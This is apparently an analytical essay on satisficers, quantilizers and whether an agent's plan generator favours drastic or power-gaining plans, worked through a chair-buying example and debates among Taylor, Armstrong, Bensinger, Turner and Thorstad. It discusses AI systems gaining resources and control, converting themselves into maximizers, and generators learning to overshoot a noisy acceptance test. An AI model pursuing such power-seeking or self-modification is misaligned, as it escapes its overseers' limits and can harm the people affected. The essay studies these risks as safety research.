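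The number of bits the generator supplies depends on what we count as an ordinary generator. If the ordinary generator proposed all five plans equally often, q1 would supply only 0.85 bits, because it proposes control of the supply chain 60 per cent of the time, which would be three times the ordinary rate instead of sixty times. The test supplies 0.01 bits either way, because its contribution depends only on how many proposals pass.

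Bits also don't measure danger. A generator that always proposed the single supplier would supply log2(1/0.30), or 1.74 bits, relative to q0, and the buyer would always take the mildest acceptable plan. One that always proposed control of the supply chain would supply 6.64 bits. The test would supply no bits in either case, because every proposal would pass.

The generator's share can be negative. Suppose a forgetful buyer thinks of the local shops 90 per cent of the time and of each other plan a fifth as often as q0 does. Only one proposal in ten passes, so the test supplies 3.32 bits, while the generator supplies log2(1/5), or −2.32. The total is 1 bit, the same as for the ordinary buyer, and both buyers choose each plan with the same probability, but the forgetful buyer takes ten draws on average instead of two. A test that supplies many bits may therefore only be making up for a poor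 generator.

### How much harm can the test add?

Suppose each option x has a cost c(x) that the value function ignores, such as damage to the furniture trade, and that no cost is negative. The agent's expected cost is the sum of q(x)c(x)/q(A) over the acceptable options. Adding the unacceptable options to this sum can only increase it, so

expected cost of the agent's choice ≤ (1/q(A)) × expected cost of a proposal.

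The test can therefore make the agent at most 1/q(A) times as harmful, on average, as an agent that carries out the generator's proposals untested. For the ordinary buyer, this limit is 2. The buyer reaches it if controlling the supply chain does 100 units of harm to the trade and the other plans do none, because an average proposal then does 1 unit of harm and an average choice does 2.

For the buyer with q1, the multiplier is only 1.01, but an average proposal already does 60 units of harm, and an average choice does 60.6. This buyer has the tighter bound but does 30 times as much harm. A low multiplier means only that the test adds little to the harm already in the generator's proposals.

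### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor reached the same kind of bound while looking for a safer alternative to maximizers. Her agent, a quantilizer, ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction, such as the best 10 per cent. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to perform them. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which announced the work in *New paper* (2015), presents quantilization as a way to formalize satisficing.

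The designer of a first-found satisficer sets the threshold, and the generator determines what fraction of proposals pass, whereas the designer of a quantilizer sets the fraction f, and the generator determines the threshold. If the fraction that passes equals f, the two agents choose with the same probabilities. The ordinary chair buyer, for instance, behaves exactly like a quantilizer that draws from the top half of q0.

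The cut-off may fall in the middle of an option or a group of options with equal value. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among the tied options in proportion to the base distribution. For example, the top 10 per cent of q0 contains all of "control the supply chain" (1 per cent), all of "buy the supplier" (4 per cent) and a third of "three suppliers" (5 of its 15 per cent). The quantilizer therefore chooses these plans 10, 40 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively.

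Taylor shows that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/f times that of the base distribution because, as before, no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely. Drawing from the top 10 per cent therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of following the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times.

She also proved that no rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A cost function could put all the harm on a single action, so a rule that stays within the bound for every cost function can't make any action more than 1/f times as likely as the base distribution does. The best such rule is quantilization, which raises the highest-valued actions to that limit, one after another, until all the probability is assigned. *When to use quantilization* contrasts it with agents that maximize utility minus a penalty for unusual actions.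 Such agents tend to settle on one fixed action, and nothing limits the damage if that action has a large hidden cost.

Quantilization also partly addresses Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer, because an agent that draws from ordinary actions will rarely draw that one. If the base distribution gives that action a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1 per cent takes it at most one time in 10,000. A first-found satisficer with the same base distribution has the same protection if 1 per cent of its proposals pass the threshold.

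### What the bound assumes about the generator

All of this protection comes from the base distribution, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilization depends strongly on how designers specify that distribution. With q1 in place of q0, even a quantilizer that draws from the top half always takes control of the supply chain, because that plan has a probability of 60 per cent under q1. A uniform distribution, the case that *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* studies, is not especially cautious either, although it sounds neutral. Over the five chair plans, it proposes control of the supply chain 20 times as often as q0 does.

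A base distribution can also have a low average cost for a reason that disappears once the test is applied. Suppose that buying from the local shops has a hidden benefit of 1, because it keeps the neighbourhood in business, and that each of the other plans has a hidden cost of 1. Under q0, the benefits and costs cancel, so the average cost is zero. The test removes the local shops and raises the average cost to 1. A bound that multiplies the average cost under q0 is still zero, so it fails here. Its derivation assumed that no cost was negative, but a benefit of 1 is a cost of -1.

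*When to use quantilization* works through such assumptions in general. If hidden effects can only be bad and are small on average under the base distribution, quantilization gives the best guarantee. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has a guarantee, where the agent follows the base distribution without selecting. If there is a limit to how bad any single action can be, the agent can safely maximize, since it can lose no more than that limit. The best choice depends on what the designers know about the effects they left out of the value function.

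Commenters on the same post apply this to hiring a teacher. A school could draw at random from the applicants whose pupils' test scores pass a threshold. This works well if the pool contains only limited "counterfeit performance", one commenter's term for high scores that come from coaching for the test. If every applicant coaches as hard as possible, the whole pool is bad, and drawing at random from those who pass the threshold does not help.

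The bound also covers only a single choice. Suppose the ordinary buyer makes ten independent purchases. Each acceptable plan is twice as likely as under q0, so any series of ten acceptable plans is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. If the harm of the series is the sum of the harms of the purchases, the multiplier is still 2. But ten individually harmless orders might together corner the market in timber, and for that kind of harm the bound guarantees only a factor of 1,024. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

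### What happens as the threshold rises?

At the threshold of 0.90 used so far, nearly all of the selection has come from the generator. As the threshold rises, the generator has fewer acceptable options to select from.

| Threshold | Acceptable plans | Bits from the test, q0 | Control taken, q0 | Bits from the test, q1 | Control taken, q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 60% |
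| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 2% | 0.01 | 61% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 2.3 | 5% | 0.07 | 63% |
| 0.97 | 2 | 4.3 | 20% | 0.23 | 71% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 6.6 | 100% | 0.74 | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.99, only control of the supply chain passes, so both buyers take it, as would a buyer with any other generator that proposes it. The ordinary buyer needs 100 draws on average and the buyer with q1 needs 1.67, but both results are 6.64 bits from ordinary proposals. The threshold supplies all 6.64 bits for the ordinary buyer but only 0.74 for the buyer with q1, whose generator supplies the other 5.91 (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding).

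If the acceptable set contains only dangerous options, no order of proposals will produce a mild choice, which limits how far the generator can be called the optimizer.

Raising the threshold favours drastic plans here because the invented numbers give those plans the highest success rates. If the single-supplier plan had a success rate of 0.9995, a high enough threshold would rule out every other plan.

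A higher threshold also weakens the safety bound, because fewer proposals pass. Suppose hidden costs are measured on the same scale as the value function and average k per proposal under q0. An agent that carries out the ordinary buyer's proposals untested has an average success rate of 0.869 and an average hidden cost of k. A threshold of 0.90 raises the success rate to 0.938, but the hidden cost may be as high as 2k, so the guaranteed result improves only if k is below 0.069. At 0.99, the success rate is 0.999 and the hidden cost may be as high as 100k, so the guaranteed result improves only if k is below 0.0013. *When to use quantilization* accordingly restricts the method to tasks where the agent only has to do somewhat better than its human demonstrators. This excludes tasks far beyond what people can do, because almost no proposals from a human base distribution would pass.

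### Is the danger in the task itself?

Some writers on AI safety think that very ambitious tasks always fall in something like the last row of the table. Rob Bensinger made this argument in 2023, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He asks the reader to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with weights that depend on length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhuman technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer). Bensinger claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

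Bensinger gives several reasons. A task this hard usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats, almost regardless of its goal. People are made of usable material, depend on resources the plan could use, and might interfere, for instance by building a rival AI. He concludes that the danger is "in the task itself" and not in some special feature of agents, though he says this holds for the vast majority of successful plans rather than all of them.

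*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes a similar argument by listing plans without assuming that any agent chooses between them. It claims that it takes few bits to specify pursuing a goal by any effective means, but a great many to specify human values, so the most common plans in the list will not respect those values.

In this report's terms, Bensinger's imagined draw is a first-found satisficer. Its base distribution q gives each plan a probability that depends on the plan's length, its test is success at the task, and it chooses an acceptable plan x with probability q(x)/q(A). Bensinger claims that under this q, dangerous plans make up nearly all of the acceptable set's probability. It would be a much stronger claim that successful plans are dangerous whichever generator proposes them, because that would require either that no mild successful plans exist or that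 every generator hardly ever proposes them.

Suppose that, by weight, only one successful plan in a billion is mild. A generator that made each mild plan a billion times as likely relative to the dangerous ones would make the odds of getting a mild plan about even. That is roughly 30 bits of selection, compared with the 5.9 bits by which q1 favours control of the supply chain relative to q0. Such a generator would exist, though perhaps nobody knows how to build it.

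### Does success favour drastic plans enough?

The odds that a successful plan is dangerous rather than mild equal the odds that the generator proposes a dangerous plan rather than a mild one, multiplied by how many times as likely the dangerous plan is to succeed.

In the chairs example, knowing that a plan succeeded tells us very little about which plan it was. If we draw plans from q0 and keep only those that work, without any threshold, the share of "control the supply chain" rises from 1 per cent to 1.15 per cent. The rise is small because the mild plans usually work too, although the drastic plan is more reliable.

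For a very hard task, the difference in success rates could be enormous. Suppose a generator proposes a million mild plans for every power-gaining one, that power-gaining plans succeed half the time, and that mild plans succeed once in a billion attempts. Successful power-gaining plans then outnumber successful mild ones by 500 to 1. If mild plans succeeded once in a thousand attempts instead, successful mild plans would outnumber successful power-gaining ones by 2,000 to 1. Bensinger's reasons support the view that gathering resources improves a plan's chances, but his conclusion also requires the difference in success rates to be large enough to outweigh any tendency of the generator to propose mild plans.

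### Are the dangerous plans shorter?

Bensinger's weights favour shorter plans, usually done by halving a plan's probability for each extra bit. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* could not see why lethal plans should dominate such a distribution. The commenter guessed the argument was that a plan to take over everything will succeed even if many of its details change, so more versions of it succeed. But a plan for taking over the world may be much longer than a simpler plan, which would lower its probability.

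Suppose a plan works if a certain L bits are right, whatever comes after them. There are 2^k ways to write k further bits, and each resulting plan has a weight of 2^−(L+k), so together they weigh 2^−L for every k. Having many versions therefore gives an approach no extra weight beyond what it gets from needing fewer bits to be right. If a mild approach needs 1,000 bits to be right and a power-gaining approach needs 1,020, the mild approach has about a million times the weight. If the numbers are swapped, the power-gaining approach has that advantage.

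Dangerous plans could be shorter than mild ones. A plan such as "build a powerful optimizer and give it this goal" may be very short because it leaves most of the details to the optimizer. This is the best case for the claim in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* that ruthless pursuit of a goal takes few bits to specify. The other half of that claim, about the complexity of human values, is weaker, because a mild plan doesn't have to describe human values. It only has to avoid violating them, as an order for 100 chairs from one supplier does. Nobody has written out a successful plan of either kind for whole-brain emulation, so nobody can compare their lengths.

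The same reader also considered an AI that searches through plans and picks the first one that seems good enough. Whether it would pick a dangerous plan is an empirical question about which plans it tends to find first, and the reader thought it odd to be confident of the answer in advance.

### Who would draw plans this way?

Bensinger expects current machine learning methods to produce systems closer to randomly sampled plans than to the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. He thinks people tend to miss this because nearly all the impressive plans they have seen came from other people, who share many values and ways of thinking.

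The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed this in a reply that Bensinger copied into the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Pope denied that stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method developers use to train neural networks, resembles drawing at random from all the networks that perform well. He also pointed out that human plans don't look like random ones, even though human brains also came from a search process. Another commenter answered that training still draws at random, only with different probabilities.

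That answer is true of any process, because we can describe every generator as a random draw from some distribution, just as we can describe any single choice as maximizing some function. Another commenter made this point and concluded that the argument needs stronger claims about the weights and how they differ from those of human learning. One participant then proposed restating Bensinger's argument to say that human biology and culture have shaped the distribution human plans come from, and that the plans of large neural networks, which lack both, will come from a very different distribution. Others replied that networks trained on human writing acquire much of what shapes human plans. The restated argument is better because it makes a claim about q that researchers could check against the plans trained systems propose.

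A real system also can't resemble Bensinger's random draw very closely, because it would need too many draws. When the test supplies b bits of selection, the agent needs 2^b draws on average. At 33 bits, that is about 8.6 billion proposals, and evaluating them one at a time, at ten hours each, would take nearly 10 million years. If 1,000 bits have to be right, the number of draws has about 300 digits, which is more selection than any threshold can provide. An AI that could do such a task in practice would need a generator that already proposed successful plans fairly often, so nearly all of the selection for success would have happened before the test.

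The other properties such a generator favours in plans depend on how it became good at proposing successful ones. Bensinger also places a requirement on the generator when he says a solution would need machinery that samples from a much narrower space of plans, which are still powerful enough to succeed at an important task but far less dangerous than most plans that would succeed.

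## Why would a generator propose high-value or power-gaining options first?

The buyer with q1 thought of controlling the supply chain six times in ten only because the example was set up that way. A real generator would need some reason to favour plans like that. Strong plans may shorten the search, exceed the threshold by a wide margin, or serve many different goals. A generator that ranks its candidates may also be able to return the best one as easily as any other. Each of these reasons holds only under certain conditions, and favouring a short search can just as well lead the generator to propose a mild plan first.

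### Keeping the search cheap

Suppose the generator has a forecast for each option before the agent examines it. Let p be the chance that the option passes the test, and c the cost of examining it, such as an afternoon of phone calls or an hour of computing. If the chances are independent and the agent stops at the first pass, the expected cost of the search is

c1 + (1 − p1)c2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)c3 + ...

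To find the cheapest order, take two neighbouring options, i and j. If the search gets as far as this pair, examining i first costs c_i + (1 − p_i)c_j on average, and examining j first costs c_j + (1 − p_j)c_i. The search continues past both with probability (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j) either way, so nothing later in the sequence changes. Subtracting one cost from the other shows that i should go first when p_i·c_j > p_j·c_i, or

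p_i/c_i > p_j/c_j.

Let p be an option's chance of passing and c the effort needed to examine it. If the options are not in descending order of p/c, at least one option comes directly before another with a higher ratio, and swapping the two reduces the expected effort of the search. The best order therefore starts with the option that has the highest p/c.

Simon worked on this problem with Kadane twenty years after his paper on satisficing. Their 1975 technical report, *Optimal Detection Search*, proves the swap argument for a class of problems that includes this one and the search for a single object hidden in one of several boxes.

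In an invented example, an ordinary plan has a 0.60 chance of passing and takes 2 units of effort to examine, so its ratio of chance to effort is 0.30. A drastic plan has a 0.99 chance of passing.

| Cost of examining the drastic plan | Its ratio p/c | Expected cost, drastic plan first | Expected cost, ordinary plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.02 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 0.198 | 5.02 | 4.00 |

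The drastic plan should go first at a cost of 3 and second at a cost of 5. The order changes at 3.3.

The cost c covers only examining a plan, not the money the buyer would spend carrying it out or any damage to the furniture trade. A plan that would ruin every chair maker in the country goes first if the buyer can check it quickly and it will probably pass.

Designers could change this by adding the harm of carrying out a plan to the cost of a successful examination, which Kadane and Simon allow to differ from the cost of an unsuccessful one. When the drastic plan has an examination cost of 3, adding harm worth 0.31 on the same scale is enough to move the ordinary plan to the front. But someone would have to measure the harm and include it in the cost.

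The drastic plan's advantage is also limited, because no plan's chance of passing can exceed 1. It goes first only if the ratio of its examination effort to the ordinary plan's is below the ratio of their chances of passing. If the drastic plan has a 0.99 chance and the ordinary plan has a 0.60 chance, the drastic plan can take up to 1.65 times as much effort to examine and still go first. That limit falls to 1.04 times if the ordinary plan's chance is 0.95, and rises to 990 times if it is 0.001. A search that minimises effort therefore strongly favours drastic plans on tasks where ordinary plans nearly always fail, and hardly favours them on easy tasks.

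A plan's p is its probability of passing the threshold, which is different from its value, even though the value in the chair example is also a probability. The single supplier delivers the chairs with probability 0.92. If the generator knows this and knows that the threshold is 0.90, the plan is certain to pass, so its p is 1. The same is true of the other three acceptable plans, so the order that minimizes search effort depends only on how much effort each takes to examine. Reducing search effort therefore gives a generator with perfect forecasts no reason to prefer a plan worth 0.999 to one worth 0.92.

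Sometimes the agent can't examine a plan until it has done other work. A buyer can't judge whether to buy the supplier before seeing its accounts. Kadane and Simon allow for this by grouping steps into blocks and comparing each block's chance of success with its expected cost. The cost of 5 in the table might be 2 for a preliminary study and 3 for the examination. The study produces no plan, but its cost counts against the plan that needs it, and the ordinary plan goes first.

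Kadane and Simon (1977), in *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems*, proved that an order is optimal for such problems if and only if their algorithm can find it. Orponen and Greiner (1990) note, however, that finding the best order is NP-hard when prerequisites can form any network without loops, so no known method stays fast on every large network. A real generator with many tangled prerequisites probably relies on rules of thumb, so p/c is better as a standard of comparison than as a description of what the generator does.

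### When the size of the payoff counts

The p/c rule treats all successes as equally good. Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) models a searcher, Pandora, who also cares how large the reward is. She faces several closed boxes, each with its own probability distribution of rewards and its own cost of opening. She opens as many as she likes, in any order, and keeps the best reward she finds.

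Leaving aside delays and interest, each box has a reservation price z, defined by

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where x is the unknown reward. If Pandora already had a reward of exactly z, opening the box would on average gain her just enough to cover its cost. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation price, then the next highest, and to stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each price depends only on its own box, so she can work them out one at a time.

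Weitzman's example has two research projects. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves the company either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At 10 per cent interest per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The company should try omega first, even though alpha costs less, finishes sooner, is less risky and has a higher expected reward. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The company can still try alpha if omega fails, but if it starts with alpha and saves 100, it stops there and gives up the chance of saving 240.

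In general, a wider spread of rewards raises a box's reservation price, because Pandora can take a high reward and decline a low one. Weitzman concludes that unlikely options with high payoffs should be "prime candidates for early investigation". Shifting probability among rewards below the reservation price z doesn't change the price, so a box whose failures are disasters ranks the same as one whose failures are useless. Ignoring this difference makes sense only if opening a box is safe and reveals everything about it. Weitzman does mention that his discount factor could be reinterpreted to include the chance that investigating a box causes a catastrophic accident.

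So a generator that follows Weitzman's rule puts many high-value options early. But that rule is for a searcher who wants the largest reward after costs, and a satisficer gains nothing extra from exceeding its threshold. If the company would accept any saving of 50 or more, alpha is certain to pass and omega has only a 0.2 chance. Ignoring the delays, their p/c ratios are 1/15 and 1/100, so alpha goes first. The generator favors omega only if it was designed for a maximizer and then combined with a satisficer's test.

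If all the boxes look alike from outside, they share one reservation price, which is the threshold in Dean's slides, and the order makes no difference. If the boxes differ, the order matters, but Pandora's stopping threshold falls as she works through the list. A fixed threshold and an informative order work best together when each box holds either a success or nothing. For a success worth R, the reservation price is R − c/p, and Pandora stops at the first success. If all successes are worth the same, she opens the boxes in descending order of p/c, and first-found satisficing is the best policy.

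Lower search costs can lead a buyer to examine riskier options first. Suppose a buyer wants the highest value after search costs and can look at two kinds of plan. Values are spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95 for ordinary plans, and between 0 and 1 for ambitious ones. If each look costs 0.005, the reservation prices are 0.918 for ordinary plans and 0.90 for ambitious ones, so the buyer looks at ordinary plans first. If each look costs 0.00125, the reservation prices are 0.934 and 0.95, so the buyer looks at ambitious plans first, even though their average value is 0.50, compared with 0.90 for ordinary plans. The lower search cost lets the buyer keep rejecting bad plans until an exceptionally good one turns up.

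Weitzman notes that his model omits, among other things, learning about one option from another, examining options in parallel, and new options that turn up at random. He warns that the rule does not readily generalize. Most generators do learn from one proposal what to expect of the next, so his result supports trying risky options early in a simple setting but doesn't show how far this extends.

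### Clearing the threshold with room to spare

High value gives a plan an advantage in the low-effort search when the test makes errors, although it gave none when the generator knew exactly which plans would pass. Suppose the buyer estimates each plan's value with a normally distributed error and accepts the plan if the estimate is at least 0.90. The table shows each plan's chance of passing for three sizes of typical error.

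| Standard deviation of the error | Local shops (0.80) | One supplier (0.92) | Three suppliers (0.96) | Buy the supplier (0.98) | Control the supply chain (0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 0.04% | 74.8% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 99.95% |
| 0.10 | 15.9% | 57.9% | 72.6% | 78.8% | 83.9% |

If designers reward the generator only when its first proposal passes, then in every row its best proposal is control of the supply chain. In the first row, the chances for the last three plans differ too little to show. On any test where a higher u means a higher chance of passing, a generator rewarded this way does best by proposing the option with the highest u, so the satisficer's generator is maximizing u.

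The advantage shrinks quickly above the threshold. With an error of 0.03, control of the supply chain passes the test 34 per cent more often than the single supplier, but only 2.3 per cent more often than three suppliers. If the plan to control the supply chain takes 3 per cent more effort to examine than the plan to use three suppliers, the p/c rule ranks it below three suppliers. A noisy test therefore strongly favours generators that avoid plans near the threshold, but only weakly favours those that propose extreme plans.

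A generator can favor power-gaining options even if they raise its chance of success only slightly, as long as nothing counts against them. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia article about AIs that do a task adequately and stop, describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car has been painted pink and 0 otherwise. Like the chair buyer with capped utility, this AI still prefers a slightly more certain plan, so it will use all the energy it can get if each extra unit always makes success slightly more likely. The article makes this point about the agent as a whole, but the point applies equally to a generator that gets a reward of 1 for an accepted proposal and 0 for a rejected one, if producing more elaborate proposals has no downside for it.

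Uncertainty about the threshold has a stronger effect than noise. Suppose the test is exact, but the generator's only information about the threshold is that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.85 and 1. The probability of passing is then 47 per cent for the single supplier, 73 per cent for three suppliers, 87 per cent for buying the supplier and 99 per cent for control of the supply chain. Control passes 35 per cent more often than three suppliers, compared with only 2.3 per cent more often under noise of 0.03.

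The generator may also never learn that it is overshooting. When the buyer accepts a plan worth 0.999, the generator learns only that the threshold is at most 0.999, which it already had good reason to believe. It would learn more by proposing the single supplier, but that risks a rejection. If rejections carry a significant penalty, a generator that starts with drastic plans can keep proposing them indefinitely, even though the buyer would have accepted much less.

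Designers can therefore weaken this incentive by telling the generator the threshold, making the test more precise, or reducing what the generator loses when a proposal is rejected. They also cannot assume that high value alone explains a high pass rate. If the test consistently overrates some kind of plan, a generator that learns from acceptances will propose more of that kind, whether or not the plans are good.

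### Plans that serve many goals

Money, information and control are useful for many purposes. Writers on AI safety call them instrumentally convergent goals, and fear that capable AI systems will pursue them almost regardless of their other goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends a mathematical version of this claim to satisficers. The result's relevance to proposals depends on the kind of satisficer it covers.

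Their satisficer has a finite set C of options, each of which leads to outcomes with known probabilities. It collects all the options whose expected utility is at least t and draws one uniformly at random. For a subset X of C, the chance that it picks something in X is

(number of acceptable options in X)/(number of acceptable options in C).

If nothing is acceptable, the formula gives zero. It contains no generator and no order.

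The theorem compares a small set of options, A, with a larger set, B. B must contain n copies of A, not just more members. This means that there are n ways of swapping outcomes in pairs, each of which turns A into a different part of B, leaves the other copies where they are, and leaves C as a whole unchanged. Shuffling a utility function's values among the outcomes produces different versions of it. According to the theorem, for any utility function, the versions that make the satisficer more likely to choose from B than from A are at least n times as numerous as those that make it more likely to choose from A than from B.

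Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or stay alive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Death is A, the two fruits are B, and n is 2. The three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. The threshold is 3, so two outcomes are always acceptable. The first two rows of the table below come from their example. The other rows apply different proposal orders to the same six cases.

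| How the agent picks | Cases that favour survival | Ties | Cases that favour death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw from the acceptable outcomes | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Highest value first | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest acceptable value first | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Fixed order: ghost, cherry, apple | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Fixed order: cherry, apple, ghost | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under the theorem, staying alive counts as seeking power because it keeps more outcomes within reach. The uniform satisficer shows this power-seeking tendency, though in four of the six cases it is as likely to die as to survive.

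The result applies to some kinds of ordered search. If a random generator proposes every option equally often, the first acceptable proposal is a uniform draw from the acceptable set, which is the rule in the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a more general version for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities and the number of options. This covers a generator that proposes the best option first and one that proposes the least valuable acceptable option first, so settling for a barely adequate option does not remove the tendency.

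The result does not cover an order that depends on what the options are. If the ghost always comes first, the agent dies whenever death is acceptable, which is in four cases out of six. A random generator that proposes the ghost 80 per cent of the time and each fruit 10 per cent of the time favours death in the same four cases. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge the general point with a rule they call "stubborn", which takes the same option whatever the utility function. Their theorem requires an agent whose choices change when its values change, a property they call retargetability. Habit and a fixed list both reduce retargetability.

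A generator that can't reach an option limits the agent in the same way. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple room by room. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals about the final screen require the player to leave. DQN, a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm, can't train a player to leave the first room, and changing the rewards for keys and swords doesn't help. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can because it searches much more widely. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better algorithms are generally easier to redirect, which would make the algorithms' choices fit the theorem more closely. If so, people would lose the protection of a weak generator as it improved.

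The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems reveal much about real agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he focuses on the 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which the satisficer result extends, and expects many of his objections to apply to its successors. One objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so an agent that values being shut down above everything else will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist.

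Thorstad also tests the argument from counting states with an invented place called Dreamland. In the original model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, whereas two rooms offer several states each. Thorstad replaces shutdown with a large network of connected states, each standing for something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around this network but can't leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem now favours going there. The theorem's defenders could accept this, but then designers could avert the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what agents do.

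Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. This seems right about agents whose values cover such things. But the acceptance test in the chair example checks only whether the chairs will arrive, so it would not reject a plan for being unethical, and the generator has scruples only if something put them there.

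These objections make the theorem a poor basis for predicting what one agent will do with one goal. It can't be used to predict what the chair buyer will do, because the buyer's goal is already fixed. But if the same generator serves many tasks, an option's usefulness for many goals could affect whether the generator proposes it, for a different reason.

Suppose a generator has a record of which plans worked on ten past tasks. Each task has one mild plan that works only for it, and a plan to acquire money and influence works for all ten. The record contains one success for each plan on each task where it works, so the power-gaining plan has ten successes and each mild plan has one. If the generator proposes plans in proportion to their past successes, regardless of the current task, it proposes the power-gaining plan half the time and each mild plan 5 per cent of the time. Only two of these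 plans are acceptable on any one task, so an agent that takes the first acceptable proposal takes the power-gaining one ten times out of eleven. If the generator counted only successes on tasks like the current one, the two plans would be equally likely.

This argument avoids the shuffling that Thorstad objects to, because it counts tasks the generator has encountered. But it holds only if the power-gaining plan has worked often enough to build up a record and the generator is bad at telling tasks apart. A generator that could tell them apart would propose a chair supplier when the task was to buy chairs, as a buyer with any experience of furniture would.

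### Taking the best candidate instead of any good one

Many methods of generating proposals involve ranking a group of candidates. Arbital argues that it would often be "just as easy to add a maximizing step", which takes the highest-ranking candidate, as to take a random high-ranking one. A designer who wants good proposals may well have the generator take the top candidate without seeing this as a safety decision.

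This argument is convincing if the generator scores all its candidates anyway, but much less so if it produces one idea after another. A generator that already has 1,000 scores can pick the largest as easily as it can pick at random from those above a threshold. If it has to evaluate candidates one at a time, maximizing takes far more work. With q0, the buyer needs two evaluations on average to find an acceptable plan, but would need 1,000 to find the best of 1,000 candidates.

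The plan itself may also include the extra optimization. In Arbital's version of a satisficer, the AI is allowed to carry out any policy that gives at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car. That includes mild policies, but also a policy that gives a 0.99999999 chance, and one in which the AI replaces itself with a maximizer. The AI could add optimization without building a complete new agent. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target, and an AI could build many things between a thermostat and an agent. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent, because a satisficer approves of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may equally approve of building a maximizer.

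Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer rests on a similar argument. Unless somebody punishes maximizers for being maximizers, a maximizer should achieve at least as much expected utility as a satisficer that has the same utility function and already has an acceptable strategy. Becoming or building a maximizer is therefore also acceptable, provided the conversion is reliable and takes few resources. If the conversion is much simpler than the original strategy, it may be the easier way to reach an acceptable outcome.

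This makes becoming a maximizer an acceptable plan, but the agent chooses it only if the generator proposes it before any other acceptable plan. Armstrong's conclusion that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximizers therefore depends on the generator proposing that plan early.

A generator may propose the conversion to a maximizer early because it is a short plan that fits almost any task. If a general argument convinces the agent that a maximizer will succeed, the plan may have a high p and a low c, and so come first in the order that takes the least effort. But an agent that doesn't trust the general argument has to check whether the new maximizer will work, have the right goal and be ready by Friday. For a chair order, those checks probably take far more effort than phoning a supplier. The conversion looks most attractive to an agent that can easily copy or modify itself and faces a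 task it doesn't know how to do.

Sometimes a satisficing agent can't meet its own threshold without changing itself. Suppose it needs an expected success rate of 0.90 over a purchase that begins with a coin toss. On tails it gets an offer worth 0.82. On heads it gets an offer worth 0.91 and, if it refuses, another worth 0.99. The agent can foresee that it would accept 0.91 after heads, so its expected success rate is 0.865, which is too low. Becoming a maximizer would raise the rate to 0.905, because the agent would then wait for 0.99. Raising its later threshold to 0.95 would have the same effect and change the agent much less. Both changes meet the 0.90 requirement, so the agent again makes whichever one the generator proposes first.

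### What puts mild options first

Several ordinary features of generators can instead put mild plans first. One is habit, which follows from the same p/c rule that can favour drastic plans. A buyer who ordered from one supplier last month knows that the plan passed and has little left to check. If the plan has a 0.95 chance of passing and takes only 0.1 units of effort to examine, its ratio is 9.5, against 0.33 for the drastic plan, which takes 3 units. A single success can therefore keep a mild plan first in the order for years. It can do the same for a drastic plan that succeeded early.

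A generator that imitates people is more clearly biased towards mild proposals. When people need chairs, they order chairs, so a generator that copies their proposals will rarely suggest buying up the timber industry. A quantilizer with a human base distribution shares this advantage, and both are limited to tasks that people can do.

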